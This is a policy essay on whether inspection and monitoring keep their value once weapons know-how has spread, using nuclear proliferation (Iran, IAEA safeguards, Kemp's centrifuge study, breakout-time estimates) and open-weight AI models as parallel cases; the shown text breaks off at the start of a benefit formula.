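# Whether monitoring still matters once a dangerous capability has spread

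## The argument from diffusion and the terms it uses

The argument from diffusion opposes monitoring on the grounds that once the knowledge behind a weapon has spread, inspecting or restricting new activity achieves nothing. People have made this argument about nuclear weapons, whose basic physics has been public for decades, and more recently about artificial intelligence (AI), where some developers publish models that anyone can download and run. Opponents reply that building a weapon takes more than knowledge, and that inspections have purposes besides keeping secrets.

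Iran is a current nuclear case. Its engineers know how to enrich uranium, which means raising the share of uranium-235 until the material can fuel a reactor or, at about 90%, a bomb. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025 and struck nuclear sites again in the war that began in February 2026. Rafael Grossi, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, doubted that bombing could settle the matter. "You cannot unlearn what you've learned," he said in March 2026, according to CBS News' *Transcript* (2026). Iran knows how to make very advanced centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, and he thought the work could go on in workshops that are not nuclear sites. Yet he also wanted his inspectors back. By November 2026 Iran had still not let them into any of the bombed plants, according to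 Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany were jointly pressing Tehran to let them in. A sceptic may fairly ask what the inspectors would accomplish there when Iran's engineers already know how to enrich uranium.

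The AI case starts with a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Suppose the model is good enough at finding software flaws to help an unskilled attacker, and people in dozens of countries have downloaded it. The developer can take down its own download page but cannot recall the copies. A government then proposes to test the next such model before release, or to make companies report their large training runs. The sceptic asks the same question about what testing is for when the skill is already out.

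It is easy to confuse the question of whether anyone can still control what is already public (such as the downloaded copies or the Iranian engineers' training) with the question of whether to monitor what is new (such as a plant under construction or a model in training). A person can believe that no one can control the downloaded copies and still want the next model tested. The argument from diffusion is meant to rule out that position.

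### What can spread

Know-how is the knowledge needed to make or do something. Tacit knowledge is the part that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, such as the feel of a weld that will hold at high speed. A capability is the practical power to produce an effect, which requires know-how, materials, equipment, people and time. Diffusion is the spread of know-how or a capability to more actors.

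A person who says that a weapon "has spread" could mean that written information, tacit knowledge, equipment, materials, or the finished product has spread. These do not necessarily spread together. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, observes that inventions typically reach new users as devices or written instructions, without the tacit knowledge needed to understand or even operate them. He uses "diffusion" only for the moment when new users gain access. Adoption comes later, when they put the technology into production or wide use, and integration comes after that, when they change their existing systems to accommodate it. He calls other states' efforts to contain or reverse the spread "stabilization".

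The objects at issue in the two cases hold quite different things.

| Object | What it contains | What its holder may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge design document | Written information: dimensions, materials, layout | Tacit knowledge, machine tools, suitable metals, uranium |
| Working centrifuge | Equipment, and whatever an engineer can learn by taking it apart | Skilled operators, many more machines, uranium |
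| Stock of uranium enriched to 60% | Material, with most of the enriching already done | Further enrichment, metalworking, a bomb design and the bomb's other parts |
| File of model weights | A trained model, close to a finished product | A computer able to run it, and anything physical that the user's purpose requires |

The work already done to enrich uranium does not have to be repeated when it is enriched further. *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that going from 60% to weapon grade takes relatively little additional effort. The last estimate of Iran's stock at 60%, in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), was 440.9 kg as of 13 June 2025. If all of it is at a full 60%, it contains about 265 kg of uranium-235. The IAEA's glossary of inspection terms (2022) sets a "significant quantity" of highly enriched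 uranium at 25 kg of uranium-235, roughly the amount for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be excluded, so the stock comes to between ten and eleven significant quantities. An owner with no way of turning the uranium into shaped metal still could not make a bomb from it.

A weights file is hard to classify as either instructions or a finished weapon. Anyone with ordinary software and a suitable computer can use it to run the model, but reading the numbers would teach them almost nothing about the data and methods used to build it. How close the file comes to a finished weapon depends on the type of harm. A model may produce a working program for breaking into a network, but for a biological weapon it produces advice, and the user still needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill.

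### Monitoring, control and time

Monitoring is the continuing collection of information about an activity. Continuity matters because a gap in the record can be permanent. In June 2022 Iran removed the equipment that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had been using to monitor the country's nuclear programme under the 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. The agency lost its running record of centrifuges, rotors and bellows, and the IAEA (2025) reported that this record could not be restored. As the example shows, monitoring covers equipment as well as nuclear material.

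Verification is the use of monitoring and inspection to judge whether a party keeps a commitment. The standard example is IAEA safeguards, the agency's system of inspections and nuclear accounting. Inspectors may be unable to reach a judgment even when no one has proved a violation. In November 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, which is a weaker statement than saying that it had.

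A supply-side control restricts access to technology, materials or information, usually through export licences. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of exporting states, publishes guidelines that cover materials, equipment, software and technology. Such controls can also require monitoring. Under the older guidelines of the Zangger Committee, another group of exporters, exports of listed items require IAEA safeguards on the nuclear material involved. The nearest equivalents to supply-side controls in AI are limits on the sale of advanced chips and security measures that keep a model's weights from leaking.

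Latency is the condition of a state that could build a weapon but has not built one, and it comes in degrees. In *The Role of Verification in Supporting Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, Muti, Christopher and Stott (2023) grant that nobody can erase the knowledge of how to split the atom, so they grade disarmament by the time and resources needed to undo it. On their scale, shipping enriched uranium abroad is more irreversible than sealing it in a store at home, because getting it back would take more of both. Latency can be graded the same way, since a state has more latent capability when it needs less time and fewer resources to build a weapon.

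Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade material for one bomb after deciding to do so. Under the 2015 deal, Iran's was at least a year, according to the Congressional Research Service. By March 2022, a State Department official put it at as little as one week. These figures cover only the material, and statements that a country is "a week from the bomb" usually leave out the work that remains. The US-based Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* lists the steps left once a state has enough enriched uranium gas: converting it to powder, making the metal core, assembling the other components and fitting the weapon to a delivery vehicle. American officials estimated in April 2022 that this work would take about a year, and in March 2023 that it would take "several months".

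AI models are divided mainly by how people can access them. Anyone can download and run the trained weights of an open-weight model, while users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service or a licensed host's. With a closed model, the company can log requests, cut off an account, and change the guardrails, which are the measures that make a model refuse or limit harmful requests. It can't do any of this with a copy on someone else's machine.

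The other division is between policies aimed at the frontier and policies aimed at a fixed capability. The frontier is the most capable AI models at a given time, so it moves. A fixed capability is a set level of performance, such as enough skill to help a novice attack a power grid. The policy analyst Helen Toner builds her case on this difference in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She argues that the cost of training the best model keeps rising, while the cost of matching any given level of performance falls steeply once somebody has reached it. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. She contrasts this with nuclear weapons, where technical progress has not kept shrinking the amount of uranium a bomb requires.

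### The argument in premises

With the terms in place, the argument is short.

1. The actors of concern already have the capability.
2. Monitoring new activity works only by denying them that capability.
3. Therefore monitoring new activity is pointless.

The reasoning is sound enough if both premises are true, because nobody can deny people what they already have. In the nuclear debate, the belief that the capability is already there draws heavily on Scott Kemp's 2014 study of national centrifuge programmes. In the AI debate, it rests on the fact that model weights cannot be recalled once published.

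Whether the argument from diffusion succeeds depends largely on who "the actors of concern" are. Iran's engineers can build centrifuges, but that doesn't mean a terrorist group can. A well-funded intelligence service may gain nothing from an open-weight model that would greatly help a teenager. The argument can therefore succeed against monitoring aimed at one actor and fail against monitoring aimed at another, so anyone who makes it should say which actor they mean.

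In a more modest version of the argument, monitoring achieves something, but not enough to justify it. Toner's objection to indefinite non-proliferation for AI is partly of this kind. As a fixed capability gets cheaper, a regime meant to contain it has to track more people and machines, and she expects it to become both more invasive and less effective. A reply to this version has to show that monitoring is useful enough to be worth the money and the intrusion, not just that it has some use.

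### Three ways to resist it

Know-how may not yet be a capability. On this view, the sceptic has shown that the actors have a great deal of know-how, perhaps only the written part, and has called that a capability. Whatever they still lack is a possible control point, meaning an input or service that an actor needs and that others can observe or restrict. Iran is again an example. The Congressional Research Service notes that, according to IAEA reports, the country does not yet have a viable weapon design or a suitable detonation system, and that it may lack experience in producing uranium metal. Montgomery would add tacit knowledge to this list. The sceptic can answer that a determined state will get what it lacks in time, and that someone with a downloaded model may need only one computer. The disagreement is then over how hard the missing inputs are to obtain, and whether anyone would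 notice the actor obtaining them.

One can also accept that the capability has spread and dispute the word "only" in the second premise. The IAEA describes the purpose of its safeguards as giving other states credible assurance and deterring violations through the risk of early detection. Safeguards can serve both purposes even if the inspected state knows how to build a weapon. The agency bases its inspection criteria on the premise that a state's ability to turn diverted material into a form fit for a weapon cannot be ruled out. For its planning figures, it also assumes that the necessary plants exist and that the bomb's non-nuclear parts are ready. On those assumptions, it estimates that conversion would take one to three weeks for pure compounds of highly enriched uranium and three to twelve months for uranium enriched below 20%. According to Muti and colleagues, reliable verification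 also gives neighbouring states less reason to keep a latent capability of their own, because it helps them tell whether a rival is cheating.

The sceptic's best answer is that a warning helps only if detecting the violation and responding to it together take less time than the violator still needs. If breakout takes less than a week, inspectors who visit once a month could miss it entirely. Defenders of inspection can reply that building a weapon takes months more, but by then the state may have hidden its uranium. For AI, the equivalent of a warning is early knowledge of what a new model can do, which is also useful only if somebody can prepare in the time it gives them.

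New activity may also produce a capability that has not spread. The argument from diffusion works for a fixed capability that the actors already hold, but nobody yet has the capabilities of next year's frontier model. Further work with an old technology can also add new know-how. Iran already knew how to enrich uranium, but its engineers learned more by running more sophisticated centrifuges. American officials judged that, because of this, even a return to the limits of the 2015 deal would have left Iran's breakout time below the original one year. In debates about AI, the corresponding idea is marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing tools already make possible. If that risk is close to zero, the sceptic is right about that release, but someone has to examine the new model to find out.

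The sceptic can still argue that any fixed capability gets cheaper over time, so today's frontier capabilities will soon run on private machines and monitoring them provides only a delay. Toner accepts the delay but considers it useful. She calls the gap between the frontier and what is widely available an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which defenders know what is coming and can prepare. They could, for example, help power and water companies rework their security or stockpile protective equipment.

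## The case that spread know-how defeats nuclear monitoring

In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US Secretary of State set up a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to prepare an American position on the international control of atomic energy. The committee gave the study to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. They included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. The consultants began by looking for a way to make inspection work, but within two months they had given up on it as the main protection.

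*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, concluded unanimously that a treaty outlawing the bomb offered "no prospect of security" if only inspection enforced it. The main objection was rivalry between countries. Developing atomic energy for peaceful purposes involves much of the same work as making bombs, so a treaty that permits one and forbids the other depends on good faith. Each government will suspect its neighbours of cheating, which gives it a reason to cheat as well. The report's writers also expected know-how to spread. Competent scientists around the world already knew the basic physics, and the writers expected the American monopoly to look very different within five to twenty years.

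They also doubted that anyone could do the inspecting. By one estimate, a single gaseous-diffusion plant, an early type of uranium enrichment plant, would need 300 inspectors. They would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists worked. Few able engineers would want a career auditing accounts for signs of bad faith. Inspectors would also fall behind the technology, and they could not search effectively for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

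Even so, Barnard and colleagues called inspection a vital component of any system of control, and they designed most of their plan to make it easier. An international authority would take over the dangerous activities, above all the production of bomb material. Inspectors would then only have to find out whether a country was running a plant that could make such material, not judge what the plant was for. Barnard and colleagues thought this was manageable because every route to a bomb began with uranium. They also required that danger signals come early enough for other nations to act on them, a condition that later critics of inspection adopted.

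### Warning that comes too late

The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the version of these ideas that the United States took to the United Nations. Countries kept control of their own plants, which inspectors visited. In his 1976 essay "Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules" (reprinted in Zarate and Sokolski's *Nuclear Heuristics*, 2009), the American nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter complained that governments had ended up relying on exactly the scheme that the 1946 consultants thought unworkable.

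Wohlstetter applied the same condition to the inspections of his own day. He pointed out that agreements on nuclear cooperation did not stop a state from designing a bomb or testing its non-nuclear parts while its stock of plutonium grew. He estimated that once the state had separated the plutonium from used reactor fuel, it would need no more than a week to turn it into metal, in a facility costing about $1.4 million. Even if an inspector noticed on the first day that the plutonium was gone, other governments would have almost no time to respond. Wohlstetter concluded that IAEA safeguards could not be effective for material that was weeks, days or hours from a bomb.

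Public discussion at the time concentrated on diversion, the secret removal of material from a civilian programme. Wohlstetter considered this the smaller problem, because a state could legally stockpile the same material and "make up its mind later" about whether to build a bomb. Suppliers were making this easier. Between mid-1968 and the spring of 1976, the United States exported 2,710 kg of highly enriched uranium and 349 kg of separated plutonium to West Germany alone.

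Wohlstetter was asking for tighter supply-side controls, though this is often read as an argument against inspection. He wanted exporting countries to agree to rule out any activity too close to a bomb to give adequate warning. Inspection could still be useful for permitted activities, which left a state with months or years of work ahead. Sokolski (2007), in *Market-Fortified Nonproliferation*, applied the same reasoning to making nuclear fuel, where he wrote that no one can detect a military diversion early enough to stop it.

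The weak point in Wohlstetter's remedy is its assumption that suppliers hold the technology. He could focus on plutonium because in 1976 he believed that an enrichment plant cost billions of dollars and took years to build. If a state can build a small one cheaply by itself, it can get past any limit exporters set.

### A plant that fits in a cafeteria

The gas centrifuge makes this possible. It is a hollow tube that spins a uranium gas at very high speed, so that the slightly heavier atoms of uranium-238 move towards the wall and the gas nearer the centre becomes richer in uranium-235. One machine separates very little, so engineers connect many of them in a cascade, each stage feeding the next. The wartime American bomb programme tried centrifuges but dropped them because it lacked reliable bearings. Engineers in the Soviet Union solved the problem after the war, and one of them, the Austrian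 prisoner of war Gernot Zippe, later repeated the work in Virginia. This history supports the consultants' worry about unfamiliar factories, because an inspector trained at the wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, would have been looking for a building that covered forty-four acres and could have missed a much smaller centrifuge plant.

Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and former adviser to the US State Department on non-proliferation, argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly all states could now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that exporters could withhold. He drew on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British government studies. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, which gives the total as 21 programmes,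 he said that he and his colleagues had also interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen nations, including Pakistan and Iran. They concluded that technology had once been a real barrier, but that the barrier had slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

Kemp argues that the weapon changed little while the rest of industry advanced. Precision tools that were state of the art in the 1950s became ordinary. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), fourteen countries acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources", a level that Kemp thought many or most developing countries could arguably reach today. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, cites a different count from the same article, that thirteen of the twenty states that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help. He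 adds that several of the others could have managed alone.

Kemp's estimate for a small plant is the most quoted part of the article. Milan (2025) reproduces the passage in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*.

| | Oak Ridge gaseous-diffusion plant, 1940s | Small centrifuge plant |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 12,000 at the wartime peak | A handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians |
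| Space | Forty-four acres under one roof | A high-school cafeteria |
| Power | Nearly three times the electricity used by Detroit | A single diesel generator |

Such a plant could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million, the low end of an estimate. That is far less than Wohlstetter's billions, partly because one bomb a year is a tiny output by commercial standards. The $20 million also covers only the enrichment, not the rest of the work on a bomb.

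A plant of this size is also hard to find. Kemp, Houston Wood and Alexander Glaser had explained why in Physics Today (2008). A typical centrifuge plant uses about 160 watts per square metre, roughly as much as a restaurant, so its heat does not look unusual to a thermal camera. A gaseous-diffusion plant uses about 10,000 watts per square metre. Most of a centrifuge plant's pipes run below atmospheric pressure, so very little gas leaks out to sample. They judged it impractical to detect a covert plant by its emissions unless someone already knew where to look. The 2008 figures do not apply to finding a plant through its suppliers, staff or uranium.

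The twenty countries in the sample had all chosen to try enrichment, and a government that starts an enrichment programme probably has more confidence in its engineers than one that doesn't. The claim about nearly all states therefore depends less on the number of successes than on the engineering argument that the requirements are fixed and ordinary industry has surpassed them. Kemp also allows that it is still hard to know how to run a research and development programme. He told MIT News that one or two states, Libya and possibly Iraq, seem to have failed at this because their own political and bureaucratic institutions held them back. He expects only a small subset of future proliferators to fail in the same way.

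### What Kemp concluded

Kemp wrote that if states can now make weapons secretly and with their own resources, institutions built around controlling technology will be inadequate, and the change "may now necessitate a return to institutions focused instead on motivations." He was blunter in interviews, telling MIT News that there was really no way to stop countries from producing centrifuges suitable for weapons, and that governments would have to fall back on "the difficult business of politics."

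Kemp uses "politics" to mean two kinds of work. Some states want the bomb because they feel threatened, and for them he would try to reduce the threat. Others want it for status, and for them he would try to build a norm strong enough that a leader who sought the bomb would be vilified. He takes the revulsion against chemical and biological weapons as a precedent. He concedes that such a norm would take time to build and would require the United States to look seriously at the usefulness of its own arsenal.

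He disputes the belief that denying technology will hold back proliferation, but he does not claim that inspection is worthless. Even on denying technology, he wants a change of emphasis. According to Nextgov, he thinks export controls still help against higher-performance centrifuges and against routes to the bomb that do not use centrifuges. Jenkins adds that controls make the work harder, because a state that cannot buy parts has to develop the machines itself and spend time troubleshooting them. For a government with weak institutions, the extra difficulty may be decisive.

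Wood, Glaser and Kemp came closer to dismissing inspection in their 2008 article. They pointed out that a centrifuge plant built to make reactor fuel can start producing weapon-grade uranium within days, and judged that this leaves IAEA safeguards "largely ineffective". This is Wohlstetter's argument applied to a newer machine. It rests on how quickly a plant can switch to weapon-grade uranium, so it would hold just as well if only three countries knew how to build a centrifuge. It also applies only to a state that already has enough centrifuges running and is willing to be seen using them this way.

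The strongest nuclear version of the argument from diffusion combines two claims that people often treat as one. Kemp's study supports the claim that many states could acquire the means to make bomb material whatever exporters do. The claim that inspectors cannot give useful warning comes from Wohlstetter and the 2008 article, and it depends on how close a state already is to a bomb. A country with good engineers but no centrifuges fits Kemp's description, yet inspectors could still give plenty of warning if they found the work early.

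### "Knowledge cannot be bombed away"

The phrase comes from the argument over Iran, where people who agree that the know-how will last have drawn opposite conclusions from it. Middle East Forum's *Is It True That Iran's Nuclear Knowledge Can't Be Bombed Away?* collects several examples. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association, which favours negotiation, argued that the United States and Israel could damage Iran's facilities, but that Iran would rebuild them faster than before because it had the knowledge and had diversified its programme. "So, what are we going to do, bomb Iran again?" she asked. The National Iranian American Council, which also backs a deal, says nobody can bomb the knowledge away. Both treat lasting know-how as a reason to seek an agreement that includes inspections, since the effect of an air raid wears off.

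Laurence Norman of the *Wall Street Journal* accepted the same premise and suggested that an effective deal would have to dismantle Iran's facilities wholesale. This also makes sense, because if the engineers will always know how to build a plant, other governments may want to be sure that those engineers would have to start from an empty site.

Jenkins had drawn the opposite conclusion in 2014, while Iran and six world powers were negotiating. He asked whether it was essential to insist on a dramatic cut in the number of centrifuges Iran operated if such limits could only ever be a hurdle. He put more weight on Iran showing that it had no interest in a bomb and accepting the existing level of verification indefinitely. In this argument, Kemp's conclusion supports inspection, because a government that no longer expects to deny a state the technology has more need to know what the state is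 doing with it.

Shay Khatiri, who wrote the Middle East Forum article, rejects the premise that know-how can't be reversed. He argues that it can be, because people hold it, and says that Iran's scientists should face a choice between defecting and being killed. His evidence is the assassination of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the programme's chief scientist, which he says set the programme back. He is partly right, since tacit knowledge does disappear with those who hold it, but he gives no estimate of how long the setback lasted. The loss of one senior manager is also little evidence that several hundred engineers can no longer balance a rotor, and a programme that has run for decades has documents and trained successors.

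Khatiri makes a better point about secret sites. If outside governments know of one, they can strike it, and if they don't, Iran is unlikely to reveal it in a negotiation. This counts against an agreement that relies on a state's own declarations, even if Iranian know-how is as permanent as Davenport believes. The slogan leaves open whether bombing, dismantling or inspecting is the best policy. To argue for one of them, each side also needs a view on how quickly Iran could rebuild and whether anyone would notice.

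### Why so few states have the bomb

An obvious objection to Kemp's account is that if nearly every state can make bomb material, there should be more nuclear powers. This assumes that states able to build a bomb will build one, a mistake forecasters have been making since 1945. In 1960 the British scientist and novelist C. P. Snow declared that all physical scientists knew a dozen or more states could have the bomb in perhaps six years. Wohlstetter, in the essay that Zarate and Sokolski reprinted, found that only three more countries had tested a nuclear explosive in the 22 years after the first British test. He concluded that "political will is the key, rather than mere competence."

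The political scientist Jacques Hymans has asked the same question about the widening gap between the states that could have nuclear weapons and the states that do. Montgomery cites him for the question and for part of an answer, which is that many programmes fail because of how governments run them. Personalistic regimes, in which power is concentrated in one ruler, seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than other governments but succeed less often, because they manage their programmes badly. Montgomery's sources for this include Hymans's *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012).

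Montgomery's own account is broader, and he finds limits at each of his four stages of technological spread. Export controls can hold back diffusion. A missing industrial base or a lack of tacit knowledge can prevent adoption, and poor management or weak motivation can prevent integration. At the stabilization stage, other states can respond with arms control or stronger norms. He counts at least fourteen transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002 and finds that they had limited success.

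His main case is one where spreading know-how ought to have worked. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, copied centrifuge plans while working for Urenco, a European enrichment company, and later sold designs and parts to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The plans were incomplete, and Urenco had already abandoned the design, which used a long rotor made of several linked sections. Such a rotor is harder to run than a short single one. The plans also didn't explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or tolerances. Pakistan gave up work on a simpler machine to follow them. Iran and Libya had the same problems and also received used and broken parts. Because the customers were all buying similar components, Western intelligence services learned what to watch for. By 2000 the Americans and British knew that Khan was shipping equipment to Libya, and in 2003 they intercepted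 a cargo whose parts they had tracked from the factory.

Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges was on balance a success for non-proliferation. That is hard to establish because it depends on what Khan's customers would have done without him. Pakistan did get its bomb, and North Korea did better than Khan's other customers. It chose a superior Pakistani design and was probably making the parts itself by 2009, although its first test, in 2006, used plutonium and owed little to Khan.

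The case is a weaker reply to Kemp than it looks. Pakistan's centrifuge took six years to complete, while home-grown programmes that kept to the simple rotor took an average of two. Montgomery takes this comparison, his most telling, from Kemp's own article. Khan's customers struggled with someone else's complicated machine, whereas Kemp claims that a state does better to build a simple one itself. The outside pressure in Montgomery's account also depended on foreign purchases that intelligence services could follow, and they have much less evidence when a programme buys nothing abroad.

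Bad management counts against Kemp's argument, because it can ruin a home-grown programme as easily as an imported one. Kemp accepts this but thinks it applies to only one or two states, whereas the studies Montgomery cites describe poor governance as a general weakness of the kind of regime most likely to want the bomb. If the studies are right, technical capacity is less widely available than Kemp's phrase "nearly all states" implies, at least among the governments that cause the most worry. Export controls would also do more good than he allows, since they hinder badly run programmes most.

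Bad management cannot explain most of the gap, though. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuge technology, according to MIT News, and neither built a weapon. Montgomery lists Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany among the states that explored a bomb and went no further. He attributes this largely to a lack of clear motivation, though he warns that motivation is hard to study. Incompetent engineering is an implausible explanation for the restraint of Switzerland or West Germany. In these cases, Montgomery's evidence supports Kemp's emphasis on motives.

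But technical obstacles also affect motives. A government deciding whether to seek the bomb considers the cost, the likely delay and the consequences of being discovered. Wohlstetter gave the cost and risks of a weapons programme as one reason the early forecasts failed, along with alliances that had made a bomb less necessary. A control that a determined state could eventually get around may still deter a less committed one. Jenkins suspects that a similar deterrent helps to sustain the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because a latecomer to the bomb "cannot be sure of getting in unscathed". That fear depends on the chance that other states will discover the programme before the bomb is finished.

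## The case that nuclear monitoring keeps its value

Defenders of inspection have accepted for decades that nuclear know-how would spread. In a booklet for general readers, the IAEA (1983) reckoned that 20 to 30 countries could already make nuclear explosives and that the number might double within decades. The agency argued that this made it "all the more important" for countries to bind themselves by treaty and to do their nuclear work in view of inspectors. It was answering sceptics who doubt that a country's peaceful use of nuclear technology makes any practical difference if a change in politics could lead it to build a bomb fairly quickly. The agency no longer expected much from secrecy. Embargoes had slowed the spread of technology, but it thought they would work less and less well, and might drive some countries to build their own plants without inspection.

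This reply depends on inspectors being useful even when the people they inspect are experts. They could be useful in several ways, some of which remain more effective than others as know-how spreads.

### Material that know-how cannot replace

An engineer who knows how to build a bomb still needs the material for it. The IAEA's planning figure for a plutonium bomb is 8 kg of plutonium. The agency monitors material partly because most nuclear materials are easy to detect and measure accurately, unlike conventional explosives, poison gases or bacteria.

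Nuclear material accounting resembles a financial audit. A plant's operator records what arrives, what leaves and what remains, and inspectors check the records by counting fuel rods, taking measurements, examining seals and reviewing camera footage. The IAEA (1985) described this work as testing the hypothesis that the state has diverted material. Inspectors work out what traces a diversion would leave and look for them. The agency compared this to airport security, which checks every bag without suspecting any particular passenger. Most anomalies have innocent causes, such as recording errors. In planning its accounting, the agency aimed for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion and a false-alarm rate below 5%.

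None of this gets harder as know-how spreads. If fifty more countries learned to build centrifuges, a missing cylinder of uranium would be just as noticeable. Accounting does have other weaknesses. The physicist Steve Fetter (1996) warned in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* that inspectors might not detect a diversion in time at large plants that handle material in bulk, where they must measure powders and liquids instead of counting items. Accounting also covers only the material inspectors know about.

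### Whether the warning comes in time

Wohlstetter's condition is that a warning must come early enough to act on. Let B be the breakout time, D the delay before anyone detects the attempt, and R the time other states need to respond effectively. The warning is useful if B > D + R.

Fetter estimated how long different countries would need to produce material for a bomb if they openly abandoned a disarmament treaty.

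| Starting point | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Developing country with little or no nuclear industry | Five years or more, including the bomb itself |
| Industrialised country with no nuclear facilities | One to two years |
| Industrialised country with a power reactor or large research reactor | Six to twelve months |
| Industrialised country with an enrichment or reprocessing plant | One to two months |
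| Industrialised country with a stock of highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium | Material available at once |

The industrialised countries in the table have similar know-how, but their times range from zero to two years. The difference comes from their plants and stocks of material, which inspectors can observe and agreements can limit. This is probably the best reply to the argument from diffusion, because it shows how much can still vary after the knowledge has spread.

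Breakout time could be twelve months, about what the Congressional Research Service gives for Iran under the 2015 deal, or two weeks, which lies between the one week an American official gave for Iran in 2022 and Fetter's one to two months. The detection delay can be taken from the IAEA's 1985 goals, which were to check unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium at least every four weeks, and low-enriched uranium every twelve months. Response times are guesswork, but we can suppose that sanctions take six months to change a government's mind and a military strike takes a week to prepare.

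With a twelve-month breakout and a four-week detection delay, other states would have 48 weeks to respond, enough to try sanctions for six months and still have 22 weeks for something else. With a two-week breakout, the state could finish two weeks before the next scheduled check. Instruments that report every day would give earlier warning. The IAEA installed detectors in Iran to observe enrichment, according to *Nuclear Non-Proliferation*, a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit group. If detectors raised the alarm within a day, other states would have 13 days, which is enough time for an ultimatum or a strike but not for sanctions to work.

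A long breakout time isn't sufficient either. If a state starts from low-enriched uranium and inspectors check the stock once a year, the delay in detection could use up the whole twelve months. By contrast, the IAEA estimated that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb parts in 7 to 10 days, well under its four-week inspection interval. By the agency's own figures, Wohlstetter was right about material that close to a bomb.

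Building the rest of the weapon may add little or no time. Fetter thought that a former nuclear power could design and make the bomb in as little as a month, and other industrialised countries within a year, but that most of this work could go on while the material was in production. The test favours combining monitoring with limits on plants and stocks, because the limits lengthen B and monitoring shortens D.

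### Deterrence and reassurance

Inspection can also affect what governments choose to do. In 1983 the IAEA aimed to make detection likely enough that a state set on having a bomb would choose some other route over secretly diverting nuclear material. It might, for instance, withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice and would alert other governments. *The Role of Verification in Supporting Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, by Muti and colleagues, adds that a cheating state may have to build hidden plants and buy parts from smugglers, which takes time and money. If other governments find out early, the state also faces months or years without a bomb to protect it.

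In *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, Roberts objects that there is "scant evidence" that the IAEA has ever prevented a diversion in time. Deterrence would leave little evidence, because a government that decides against cheating does not announce it. For the same reason, defenders can't cite the absence of diversions as proof of deterrence. The IAEA itself thought in 1985 that deterrence would matter in very few cases, if any, since states accept inspections voluntarily and not "to deter themselves".

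It put more weight on reassurance, because distrust between states could motivate them to seek the bomb. The spread of know-how makes monitoring more valuable for this purpose. Once a rival that couldn't build a bomb becomes able to, a government has to judge what the rival is doing, and without inspections it may assume the worst.

American and Soviet arms control is the clearest example, since both sides already had thousands of nuclear weapons and no inspection could deny them the capability. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes how the START I treaty of 1991 limited each side to 6,000 warheads on its long-range missiles and bombers, with on-site inspections under a 74-page protocol. Fetter believed that the two governments would not have signed or ratified the treaty without the inspection provisions. START I contradicts the diffusion argument's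 assumption that monitoring works only by denying a capability. By April 2026, the last treaty of this kind between the two countries had expired with nothing to replace it.

Monitoring reassures only governments that believe the inspectors. In June 1981 Israel bombed a research centre in Iraq, although Iraq had accepted IAEA safeguards and the agency considered it compliant. The agency insisted that its planned inspections of the centre's reactor would have detected any diversion. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a secret Iraqi weapons programme, which made Israel's distrust look more reasonable.

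### A record to compare with later findings

Inspectors who visit a plant for the first time find many oddities. Some are mistakes, some come from the way the plant operates, and a few may be signs of cheating. Muti and colleagues argue that a baseline, built from a state's first declaration and refined through years of observation, helps inspectors tell these apart. This record is no less useful when a state is skilled at building centrifuges, and it may be more useful, since a skilled state has more ways to cheat.

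Inspectors cannot always recover a lost baseline, as the gap in Iran's centrifuge record shows. After North Korea expelled inspectors in 2009, other countries had to rely on satellite images, airborne particles and seismic readings, according to an article republished by Georgia Tech. Inspectors should therefore start a record before anyone suspects a violation, even though it seems least necessary then.

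Fetter likewise expected estimates of how much bomb material a nuclear power had produced to be uncertain by at least several percent, even with full cooperation. For a country that had built a large arsenal, that could be enough material for hundreds of warheads. The error hardly matters while the country has tens of thousands of warheads, but it matters a great deal once the declared total approaches zero. For this reason, he wanted the nuclear powers to begin declaring and verifying their stocks at once.

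### A rough model of the benefit

A simple formula shows how the spread of know-how could change the value of monitoring:

yearly benefit = p × d × r × L

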